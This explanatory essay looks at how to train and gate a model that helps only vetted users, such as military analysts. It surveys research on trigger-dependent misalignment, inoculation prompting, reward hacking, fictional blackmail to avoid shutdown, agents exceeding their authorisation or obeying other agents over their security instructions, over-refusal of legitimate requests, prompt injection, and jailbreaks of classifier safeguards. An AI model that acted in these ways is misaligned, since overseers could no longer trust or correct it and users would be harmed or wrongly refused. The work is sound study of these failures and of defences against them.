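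Where the remaining misbehavior appears matters a great deal to an army, because a military system prompt could state a purpose in every conversation, while a stated purpose might occur only now and then in a public chatbot. If a military model behaved like GPT-4.1, analysts would see the misbehavior and strangers without the prompt wouldn't. The misbehavior wouldn't be limited to targeting, because the bad answers in these experiments covered all kinds of subjects.

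### When bad behavior depends on a trigger

In a version of the insecure-code experiment with a trigger, the model was broadly misaligned when the trigger was present and behaved well otherwise. In conditional training, the analyst's credential takes the place of the trigger. If the examples of restricted help suggest a malicious assistant, the credential could bring out broad misalignment as well as the permitted help with target lists.

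Dubiński and colleagues showed how a model can learn such a condition even when nobody inserts a secret string. They trained GPT-4o on generated recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and 80% were safe dishes without fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and it did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

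Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced much larger gaps. The researchers tested these models with a system prompt that told them to give their answer as a Python string. For models whose training data was 20% insecure code, the results were:

| Model | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, code-style system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
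| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |

Even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code, the model showed some misalignment when given the prompt. Developers usually train on mixtures like this, and the four-case grid for the army's model also mixes restricted help for analysts with refusals and ordinary work. The refusals and ordinary work could make the model look safe overall, while any damage from the restricted examples appeared only in conversations with a valid credential.

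This separation benefits the public, because people without the credential would mostly get the well-behaved model. But the separation isn't complete. Mentioning a fishing trip still set off some bad behavior, even though it has little to do with poisoned recipes. If the credential is a phrase such as "for authorized military use", an ordinary message about the army might have some of the same effect. A string of random tokens, like SudoLM's key, is less like ordinary text and would probably be harder to trigger by accident, although these experiments didn't compare the two kinds of credential.

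### Telling the model that the behavior is allowed

Inoculation prompting is a deliberate use of the same idea. During training, the developer adds an instruction that requests or permits the bad behavior, then leaves it out once the model is in use. The model can then learn the bad behavior as obedience to an unusual instruction, which makes training less likely to change how it behaves without one. In 2025, Tan and colleagues used this method on GPT-4.1-mini and reduced emergent misalignment from about 20% to about 3%, according to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary.

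MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used the method in a more realistic setting, Anthropic's own reinforcement learning environments. They studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by fooling the tests that check a program. Models that learned to do this also became misaligned in other ways. Telling them during training that reward hacking was acceptable changed what they learned from it and reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude.

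This is the best evidence that permission can limit the side effects of training. An army might similarly state in every relevant training example that the user is authorized and that help with targeting is appropriate. But Anthropic removes the inoculation prompt after training, whereas the army would keep its statement of permission because the model needs it to decide whom to help.

Using an inoculation prompt after training can bring back the behavior it was meant to suppress. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. When a question used the same distinctive format as those 90 examples, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying.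 In nine of ten runs, this largely or completely suppressed the behavior when there was no system prompt. When the training prompt was restored, the model called itself Hitler almost every time.

Related instructions also triggered the behavior, including a request to be funny when roleplaying and even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character. The results varied widely from run to run. A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might have, worked much better. Only very similar prompts brought the behavior back.

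*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) gives a partial explanation. Prompts bring back more of the suppressed behavior when they put the model in an internal state close to the one the training prompt produces. This similarity predicted the effect better than wording alone. It would help explain why an instruction with the opposite meaning can still trigger the behavior, and why developers can't find every trigger by reading prompts.

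Several things could explain why Anthropic's result was good and these were poor. Dubiński and colleagues mostly trained models on answers that other models had written, while in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers. To test whether this mattered, they trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies. With the training prompt restored, 21.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned when it had learned from another model's lies, compared with 11.6% when it had learned from its own. Reasoning also reduced misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 18.4% after training on answers from a model that hadn't reasoned, and 3.1% after training on answers that included the full reasoning.

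An army could apply both lessons by having the model write its own examples of authorized help and reason about the permission before each answer. The written comparison in Chain-of-Authorization is already a similar reasoning step. It might limit side effects as well as control access, but the reported experiments concern access and accuracy, so this would need testing.

Dubiński and colleagues also suspect that permission works less well for behavior that a model already associates strongly with evil. In their experiments, triggers brought back the Hitler persona almost every time, but they brought back misalignment from insecure code at most 31% of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking, which is arguably milder than either. It is hard to say how strongly a model associates target selection with evil, since its training data covers both lawful military planning and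 massacres. Training examples that look like professional staff work should be safer than ones that dwell on killing.

### Stopping early and retraining

A developer can also try to stop training before the model becomes misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training on insecure code, and found that most models learned the task before they became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had mastered at least 93% of the task after eight of 40 steps, with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven training runs that led to emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it and preserved at least 90% of what the model had learned. In the other two, stopping early preserved 75% and 87%.

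Early stopping needs no new data and works with any model whose developer can save copies during training. OpenAI doesn't offer customers these copies of GPT-4o, so the researchers used a much smaller learning rate instead, which removed about 77% of the misalignment and kept about 98% of the task performance. Early stopping works less well when the new task is close to the behavior the developer wants to avoid. After training on medical material, it prevented general untruthfulness in only 67% of cases. Military work might be difficult for the same reason, since helping with lawful violence is close to helping with unlawful violence.

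Stopping training early may also leave a model with a tendency to misbehave. Under adversarial prompts, the copy of Qwen3-235B that had stopped early behaved much like the fully trained one. The early-stopped copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 did better, degrading about as much as the version trained on secure code. Ordinary tests therefore may not show a developer how a copy will respond to adversarial prompts.

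Training a damaged model on good examples produces a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code, which would mean repair takes very little data. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and reduced the misalignment rate to near zero on the standard questions. With the code-style system prompt it was still 0.41%, about ten times as high, but far below the 20% or more that remained after mixing in the same data. Retraining therefore looks like a useful but incomplete repair.

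Safety training on chat can leave a model misaligned in other kinds of work. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave ordinary safety training to models that had become misaligned after learning to reward hack. The training removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agentic tasks, where a model takes actions with software tools. A military model that searches databases and requests satellite images would need safety training on that kind of work.

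### Teaching the reasons for good behavior

Training on narrow bad behavior can affect a model's behavior widely, but Anthropic has had mixed results getting the same spread from narrow good behavior. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional scenarios in which a model can reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%.

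The training worked much better when the assistant also explained its values, reducing the rate to about 3%. A larger set of such examples, about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%. Quite different conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, achieved the same result with 3 million tokens. The advice was effective mainly because Claude had rewritten each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, and without that step the rate was 19%.

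The conversations also improved the model's behavior in a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios like the test made much less difference outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was trained directly on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also reduced blackmail, from 65% to 19% in one experiment.

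None of this research tested training a model to do dangerous work only for authorized users, but it suggests how to do so. Fine-tuning only on thousands of target lists and refusals would leave the model to infer why the responses differ. A developer could also include conversations that explain why an analyst may receive a list, why a stranger may not, and why neither may have help attacking a school. If Anthropic's results carry over, these explanations should help the model handle cases that the examples didn't cover. They would also make the model less likely to treat the restricted examples as the work of a malicious assistant.

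Even good training may not spread far. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. However, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to develop fixes for ten known problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals). The best fixes also worked on a test the agents hadn't optimized for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

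These findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Weaker refusal in other domains is one such failure, so a developer who checks for it has a fair chance of fixing it. Bad behavior that appears only in response to an unknown trigger is harder to fix, because the developer has to find it before measuring it.

### What happened to a real military model

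Most of these experiments used artificial data. EdgeRunner 20B is a real military model, although its developer removed refusals by editing the weights rather than by further training. At the setting the company highlights, the edited model's answer rate on the veterans' questions was 66.5 percentage points higher than the original's, and its scores on other military tasks fell by 2% on average.

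That looks like a good bargain if the only cost is military skill. FitzGerald and colleagues also report how often the edited model refused the non-military prompts that guided the edit. These figures aren't a proper safety test, but they show what happened to refusals outside the military domain:

| Strength of the edit | Refusals on non-military prompts | Veterans' questions answered | Average change in military scores | Change in TruthfulQA score |
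|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 95% | 3.3% | −0.3% | +1.0% |
| Light | 87% | 29.6% | +0.3% | −6.9% |
| Highlighted setting | 57% | 69.5% | −2.0% | −13.0% |
| Strong | 10% | 93.1% | −14.3% | −17.3% |

At the highlighted setting, the model still refused 29% of the veterans' questions, but it had stopped refusing more than a third of the non-military prompts. Even when it answered only half of the veterans' questions, it had lost about a quarter of its refusals elsewhere. The edit weakened a general tendency to refuse, not one specific to military questions. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that, in the long run, military models should instead lose only the safety behaviors that obstruct a mission and keep the rest, such as protections against harassment and the disclosure of personal information.

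The fall in the TruthfulQA score is harder to interpret. Emergently misaligned models also do badly on this test, but so might a model that has only become less accurate. When the researchers looked at mistakes by heavily edited models, they found no major pattern except that the reasoning was wrong more often. The table gives no evidence that the model became malicious, but it doesn't rule that out.

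The paper's main text doesn't separately test whether the edited model gives harmful help outside the military domain. A falling refusal rate shows that the model is more willing to answer, not that its answers would help a criminal. The researchers also didn't report asking the model the kinds of questions that Betley and colleagues used to find bad behavior nobody had asked for. The experiment therefore shows that refusals weakened beyond military subjects, but it doesn't show how dangerous the edited model became.

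Published research on security models leaves a similar gap. Chua and colleagues found in 2025 that training on medical and security data caused more emergent misalignment than training on insecure code, and Dubiński and colleagues reproduced conditional misalignment with bad security advice. A model that gives bad advice acts against the person asking, so these results are weak evidence about a model like GPT-5.5-Cyber, which does what a vetted security researcher requests. Scores comparing such a model with the ordinary version on fraud, self-harm and honesty would be much more informative, but Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov, for example, included no such comparison.

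## False claims of identity and misused accounts

Even a well-trained model will help the wrong person if its evidence about that person is false. Suppose the army's model gives ranked target lists only to analysts with permission. A stranger might get one by falsely claiming to be an analyst, by writing text that looks like a message from the army's server, or by logging in to an analyst's account. A real analyst might also use a genuine login to get a list and sell it. The model has different information in each case, so each needs a different defense:

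| Failure | What the model can tell | What it can't tell | Main defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrue claim in a prompt | That the user made the claim | Whether the claim is true | A check of permission outside the conversation |
| Text that imitates a trusted source | Where the text came from, if the application labels it | Who wrote unlabeled text | Labels that users can't forge, and training to respect them |
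| Stolen or shared account | That the account has permission | Who is at the keyboard | Stronger sign-in and device checks |
| Vetted user acting outside the permitted purpose | Whether the request fits the user's assigned work, if the application describes that work | What the user will do with the answer | Narrow permissions, use limits and review of logs |

### How much a claim is worth

On a public service, a claim of authority is weak evidence that a user is vetted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people ask for restricted help and 1 in 1,000 of them is vetted. If 90% of the vetted users and 5% of the others claim authority, only about 2% of the people who claim it are vetted. The company could instead use an outside check, such as a login. If 99% of vetted users and 1 in 10,000 of the others pass it, about 91% of the people who pass are vetted.

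| Evidence | Vetted users | Other users | Share who are vetted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Claims authority | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Passes the outside check | 990 | about 100 | 91% |

A model that believed every claim would help more than 50 strangers for each vetted user. Bayes' rule shows why the two kinds of evidence differ so much:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of vetted users who supply it ÷ share of others who supply it)

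The odds that a user is authorized start at 1 to 999. A claim of authorization multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, and passing the outside check multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900. Requiring both would add little, because someone who has stolen an account will also make whatever claim the model requires.

How often the claim is true also depends on the share of users who are vetted. On an army network where nine users in ten are vetted, the same claim would be true 99.4% of the time, but mainly because few strangers could get onto the network. On the public service, it would be true 0.09% of the time if every stranger learned to make it.

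Even 91% may not be good enough. If giving a list to a stranger again does ten times the harm of withholding one from a vetted user, the 100 wrong passes cancel out the benefit to the 990 vetted users. A check that wrongly passed 1 in 100,000 strangers would let in 10 of them, and 99% of the people it passed would be vetted users.

### How models respond to claimed roles

A claim of identity should still count slightly in the user's favor if honest users make it more often than dishonest ones. In two 2026 studies, such claims counted against the user.

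*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 legitimate requests from a US student competition in which teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. Three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorization, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. Among requests that contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", they refused 50.0% of those that mentioned authorization and 28.7% of those that didn't.

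Students may have mentioned their authority mostly when making sensitive requests, which would explain some of the gap. The researchers therefore reworded the refused requests without the mention of authorization, and the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but some of the fall may be due to chance, because a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Judging by the overall refusal rate, only about 6% of the requests mentioned authorization.

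Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*, ran a cleaner experiment on four small open models that a court might run on its own computers. They used 1,000 harmless requests that sounded harmful, and sent each one with and without a statement about the user's job. In English, claiming to be a defense lawyer or a supreme court's legal counsel raised refusals in three of the models, typically by a factor of 2 to 20. The researchers also tested the supreme court claim in French and German:

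| Model | French refusals, no claim | French refusals, with claim | German refusals, no claim | German refusals, with claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 165 | 461 | 160 | 521 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 62 | 125 | 40 | 74 |
| Apertus 8B | 14 | 250 | 19 | 31 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The claim made Apertus refuse about 18 times as many requests in French but barely changed its refusals in German. This difference is hard to explain as a judgment about whether the user was telling the truth. For Gemma and Apertus, the claim also caused more refusals than a standard jailbreak did.

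Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. Models may have learned that people who attempt jailbreaks often claim to be authorized, or the claim may mark the subject as sensitive. Either way, a soldier who explains the purpose of a request may be worse off than one who says nothing. Yet models readily accepted the claim that drone footage came from a game. They may be less likely to accept a claim of authority than a claim that the task is harmless. Neither study used genuinely harmful requests, so neither measured whether false claims also get strangers more help.

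A statement of authority could matter more for an agent, because one refusal can stop the whole job. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, May 2026) tested agents on 30 small security tasks in a sealed environment. Each task required the agent to find a flaw, check whether an attacker could reach it, show that someone could trigger it, confirm that a patch worked, or write a report. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 4, along with versions of each that other people had altered to refuse less.

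The researchers tried the statement of authority only on Gemma 4 31B, running each task five times. With an ordinary prompt, the model succeeded in 1 of 150 runs. With a prompt that also described the work as local, authorized, defensive and contained, it succeeded in none. On a smaller set of tasks, it scored 0 out of 50 with each of three other wordings. The altered version of the model succeeded in 21 of 150 runs with the ordinary prompt.

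None of these 31B runs contained a refusal, so they don't show that stated permission is useless or that removing refusals works. The standard model failed for more ordinary reasons. In one run, it read the right file but named the wrong function. The altered Gemma also did far better than the standard model on everyday coding tasks, succeeding in 40% of runs on one set where the standard model succeeded in none. The altered versions of Qwen and Llama did no better than the originals on security. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a statement of authority would affect an agent that was refusing.

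Some models reject a claim at first and then accept it without any better evidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user had helped develop them, and all five said they couldn't confirm it. The researchers then asked for a test that would identify a real developer. Claude declined because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT wrote some questions but said the answers could only demonstrate knowledge. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 each wrote a test and accepted the user as a developer after marking answers that the researchers had prepared from public information and general engineering knowledge.

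This seems to have done little damage. Qwen and Mistral responded that the new status gave the user no extra access, and Llama still refused to reveal passwords and similar secrets. But a model's statement about what it would do is weaker evidence than its response to a restricted request. The greater danger is that an application will save the model's conclusion about the user and other software will rely on it. Abbas and Xu recommend never changing a user's recorded identity or permissions based on what a model concludes in conversation.

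### Text that imitates a trusted source

An attacker can also write text that seems to come from someone with more authority, such as the company running the service. The text might be in the attacker's own message or in a document that an honest analyst asks the model to summarize. For example, a supply report could contain an instruction to email the target list to an outside address. The application's source labels should expose the false source, but the model reads labels and messages as one sequence of tokens. It has to learn to trust the label over any claim in the text about where it came from.

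OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-5-Mini to do this. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, keep the Model Spec's order of system, developer and user, and rank any text that comes from a tool, such as a web page, below all three. Let B be the set of responses still allowed, which starts as every possible response. For each source in turn, let C be the set of responses that follow its instructions. Then

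B becomes B ∩ C if any response is in both sets, and otherwise stays the same.

If the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model cannot follow both instructions, so it ignores the user's request. If the user instead asks for an answer in French, the model can follow both by answering in French without revealing the PIN.

During training, another model wrote messages designed to break the higher-ranked rule, tried them on GPT-5-Mini and revised them according to the results. The rules were simple enough for a short program to check whether each response followed them. Guo and colleagues then recruited 127 people to attack the finished model, with a bounty of usually $510 to share among those who succeeded at the same task:

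| Version | Tasks on which an attacker succeeded | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second check on each answer | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The trained model also resisted fake system messages better, although the researchers had kept that kind of attack out of the training. Its score for user preference fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.40. Training also had to include harmless requests that looked forbidden, because without them the model's score for avoiding needless refusals was 0.83 instead of 0.95.

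This is a large improvement, but attackers still succeeded on about one task in nine, after an average of 52 attempts per task. An army could limit how often an account can attempt a task. It has less control over outside documents, since an enemy can plant the same instruction in thousands of them.

Other training methods also look promising. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, wrote 9,544 artificial examples in which the system and the user each gave an instruction for transforming the other's text, so that the model could obey only one of them. Training on these examples raised performance with conflicting instructions, measured as a share of performance without them, by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B, on realistic tasks unlike the examples. They didn't test the trained models against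 attackers who adapt to them. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes training models to think, before answering, about how the system's and user's instructions relate.

According to OpenAI's account, which Chen and colleagues relay, some of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a 2026 evaluation had treated messages from other agents as permission to override their security instructions.

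Ranking instructions resolves conflicts between them, but a false claim of identity may not conflict with any instruction. If the system prompt instructs the model to help analysts, the model can follow that instruction and still help a stranger who falsely claims to be one. The system prompt therefore has to define what counts as permission, such as a label that only the server can write.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models use such labels. The researchers first examined four related open-source programs that connect models to chat services and tools. None gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what the user was allowed to do. The researchers then wrote 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair had the same request and the same document, if there was one, but the server gave different information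 about the user or the document's author, so the model should act in one scenario and refuse in the other.

Without verified labels on documents and a list of permissions, the ten models got only 5.8% of the pairs right, and those by chance. With them, the models got 49% right. Almost all of the improvement came from refusing unauthorized requests. The share of these that the models wrongly carried out fell from about 60% to around 15%, based on the published totals, while the share of authorized requests they failed to carry out fell only from 39% to 37%. When the models gave a reason for not carrying out an authorized request, they most often cited the sensitivity of the material, such as staff records, even though the user was allowed to have it.

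This fits the studies of claimed roles. General models don't become much more helpful when they learn that a user is authorized, even when the information comes from the server. Siu and colleagues calculate that software blocking every unauthorized action would raise the share of correct pairs only to 63%, because it can stop a wrong action but can't make the model take the right one. A military developer would have to change the model itself to reduce how often it wrongly refuses authorized users, and training it on examples labeled with the user's authorization seems the obvious approach.

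### Stolen and shared accounts

When a thief logs in to an analyst's account, the server's label is genuine and the model is right to follow it. The model might detect unusual questions coming from the account, but a new assignment could also explain them. Protection has to come mostly from login security and from whoever controls the accounts.

Restricted access to a model can fail quickly, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would release the model only to a limited group of companies because it could enable dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported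 that they had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that the group used the access of one member, an outside contractor for Anthropic, and guessed where the model was. The guess drew on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. It had no evidence so far of any effect on its own systems, according to The Next Web.

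These reports don't establish how the other members got in. They may have shared the contractor's login, or the contractor's account may have opened a model it had no permission to use. In the second case, the system would have authenticated someone without checking whether that person was authorized to use the model.

Three common defenses would have helped to different degrees:

- Phishing-resistant sign-in uses a cryptographic key on a phone or small device, which works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything reusable. It would have stopped the group from using a stolen or forwarded password. But nothing in the reports suggests that anyone tricked the contractor, and a willing contractor could have signed in and let the others use the open session.
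- Device checks accept logins only from computers that the employer manages. They would have kept the other members from connecting on their own machines, unless the contractor passed their questions along from a work computer.
- Use limits cap how much an account can do, or restrict it to certain tasks. They couldn't have prevented the first request. They might have exposed or shortened the weeks of use that followed, but a few people asking ordinary questions are hard to distinguish from a legitimate tester.

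A more direct defense would have been for the server to check every request against a list of accounts allowed to use this model. A hard-to-guess address no longer protects a model once someone guesses it, and a secret key in a prompt similarly fails once someone copies it.

About 40 companies had legitimate access to Mythos Preview. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that this probably meant thousands of people and that a leak "was bound to happen". To illustrate with invented figures, if 5,000 people each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of letting in an outsider, the chance that at least one of them does is more than 99%. Vetting a company therefore provides much less assurance than vetting the people who will use the model.

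### Vetted users who exceed their purpose

An analyst can also misuse access without sharing the account. If the analyst has permission to rank targets in one district for one operation, the server can put the district and an end date in the permission label, and software or the model can then reject a request about another district. But no label, sign-in method or instruction ranking will stop an analyst from requesting a permitted list in order to sell it.

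The army could still limit the damage by requiring a second person to approve especially sensitive requests, or by capping the number of lists each analyst can request per week. If analysts normally need five lists a week, a cap of ten would rarely restrict them, and a corrupt analyst could leak at most ten before a weekly review. Investigators could also use logs to find out who had requested a leaked list, which may deter some people from selling one.

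Keeping logs is also risky, because a record of every request for targets would be valuable to an enemy. Businesses have similar worries about their secrets. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a system in September that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, which means the company doesn't keep customers' prompts and answers. This monitoring could catch requests that look harmful at the time. But if a dishonest request looked normal and was discovered only months later, investigators would have to rely on whatever records the customer had kept.

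An agent can exceed its authorization even when the user follows the rules. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks that limited what the agent was allowed to do, and the agents exceeded those limits in 19.2% of runs. Ordinary pressures in the task caused this more often than planted instructions did. More reasoning didn't reliably prevent it, but having the agent check with the user before finishing helped. An army's logs should therefore record each action the agent takes as well as the analyst's request, or investigators may blame the analyst for something the agent did unasked.

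## Classifiers and routing outside the model

A developer can also give different users the same model and vary only the safeguards around it. Anthropic did this on June 9, 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of companies that defend important software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

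### One request, two products

Suppose a stranger asks Fable 5 for a working exploit for a known software flaw. Classifiers smaller than the main model check the request and anything Fable 5 starts to write. If one detects offensive hacking, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, which was Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and tells the stranger about the switch. Opus 4.8 might explain how to fix the flaw or refuse, but it can't give the stranger anything beyond its own abilities.

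If a security engineer at one of the vetted companies sends the same request to Mythos 5, the same weights process it. But Anthropic has lifted the cyber safeguards, so nothing diverts the request and Mythos 5 can write the exploit. The engineer doesn't need a secret key or a special statement in the prompt. Anthropic keeps all traffic on both models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

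Let c(x) be 1 if a classifier flags request x and 0 if not, and let e be 1 if the user's account is exempt from that classifier. If S(x) is the strong model's answer and W(x) is the weaker model's, the user receives

f(x, e) = W(x) if c(x) = 1 and e = 0, and S(x) otherwise.

The classifier only has to recognize the topic of a request, and ordinary software looks up the user's account, so neither the classifier nor the main model has to learn anything about who is asking.

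Anthropic can lift a different set of safeguards for a different profession. At the launch it announced a planned version for biologists, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones still in place. These are the models that would answer a flagged question under the June plans:

| Version | Cybersecurity question | Biology or chemistry question |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, for the public | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
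| Mythos 5, for cyber defenders | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Planned version for biologists | Opus 4.8 | The full model |

The entry for cyber defenders' biology questions is an inference, since Anthropic mentioned only the cyber safeguards as lifted for them.

Telling users about a fallback helps attackers a little, because they learn which wordings set off the classifier. Anthropic at first hid one of Fable 5's safeguards, which covered work on building advanced language models. After criticism it made that safeguard visible too, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". Making safeguards visible seems better, because an honest researcher who gets a poor answer can't otherwise tell whether the model is limited or the user is restricted.

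### How often the classifiers trigger, and how well they hold

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts correct and mistaken fallbacks together, so it isn't a false alarm rate. It also averages over all users. If 3% of sessions came from security engineers and biologists, every one of those sessions could have included a fallback and the average could still have been below 5%.

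Security professionals complained about the safeguards. The trade publication SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as writing that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code triggered them. These are anecdotes, but the 5% average would hide how often the safeguards affect people in this field.

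Anthropic tested the classifiers' protection by running a set of hacking tests with Fable 5 configured to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. The model made no progress on any of the tests, but they did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. One outside partner tried to evade them with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests.

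Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, in which outsiders looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had less time but made progress towards finding one.

A thousand hours is about six months of full-time work for one person, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for an intelligence service. The institute's progress in a short test suggests that attackers' skill matters at least as much as the hours they spend. Anthropic judged breaking the cyber safeguards to be "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Its stated goal is to make any remaining jailbreak take so much time and so many resources that Anthropic can catch attackers before they use the jailbreak widely. That depends on the classifiers, the stored traffic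 and someone examining that traffic.

### The safety margin

A classifier will misjudge some requests that fall close to the line between harmless and harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company allows for these errors. Its classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which could come from a defender or an attacker. They also block a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

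To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones:

| | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed (of 1,000) | 50 | 5 |
| Harmless requests flagged (of 999,000) | 999 | 19,980 |

The larger margin stops 45 more harmful requests and diverts about 19,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 420 for each harmful one. That would be a terrible tradeoff if the harmful requests were for help with petty fraud, but possibly a good one if they were for help with attacks on power grids. The fallback improves the tradeoff because someone whose harmless request gets flagged still receives an answer from Opus 4.8, so each mistake does much less harm than a refusal would.

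A wide margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve, because a technique that slightly shifts the boundary of what is blocked is likely to unlock only harmless requests. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which mostly get a user into the margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behavior, and universal ones.

### The Amazon report

Amazon researchers soon found that they could get past Fable 5's safeguards by wording prompts in a certain way. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The researchers' report led the US government to put export controls on both models on June 12.

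Anthropic counts this as a minor jailbreak. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it asked to write the demonstration could do so, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic had an interest in calling the jailbreak minor, since its two best models were offline at the time. But it named the models it tested, and some were available to anyone, so Amazon or the government could check the results.

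Anthropic nevertheless trained a stricter classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The US Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both versions extraordinarily strong.

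The direct safety gain from this change looks small. A flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker who wanted only those would lose very little. Programmers with harmless requests would get weaker help more often. The strongest argument for the change is that an attacker who can get into the margin may learn how to go further. The change also removed the fault that had alarmed the government, which presumably mattered a good deal to the company because it wanted its models back online.

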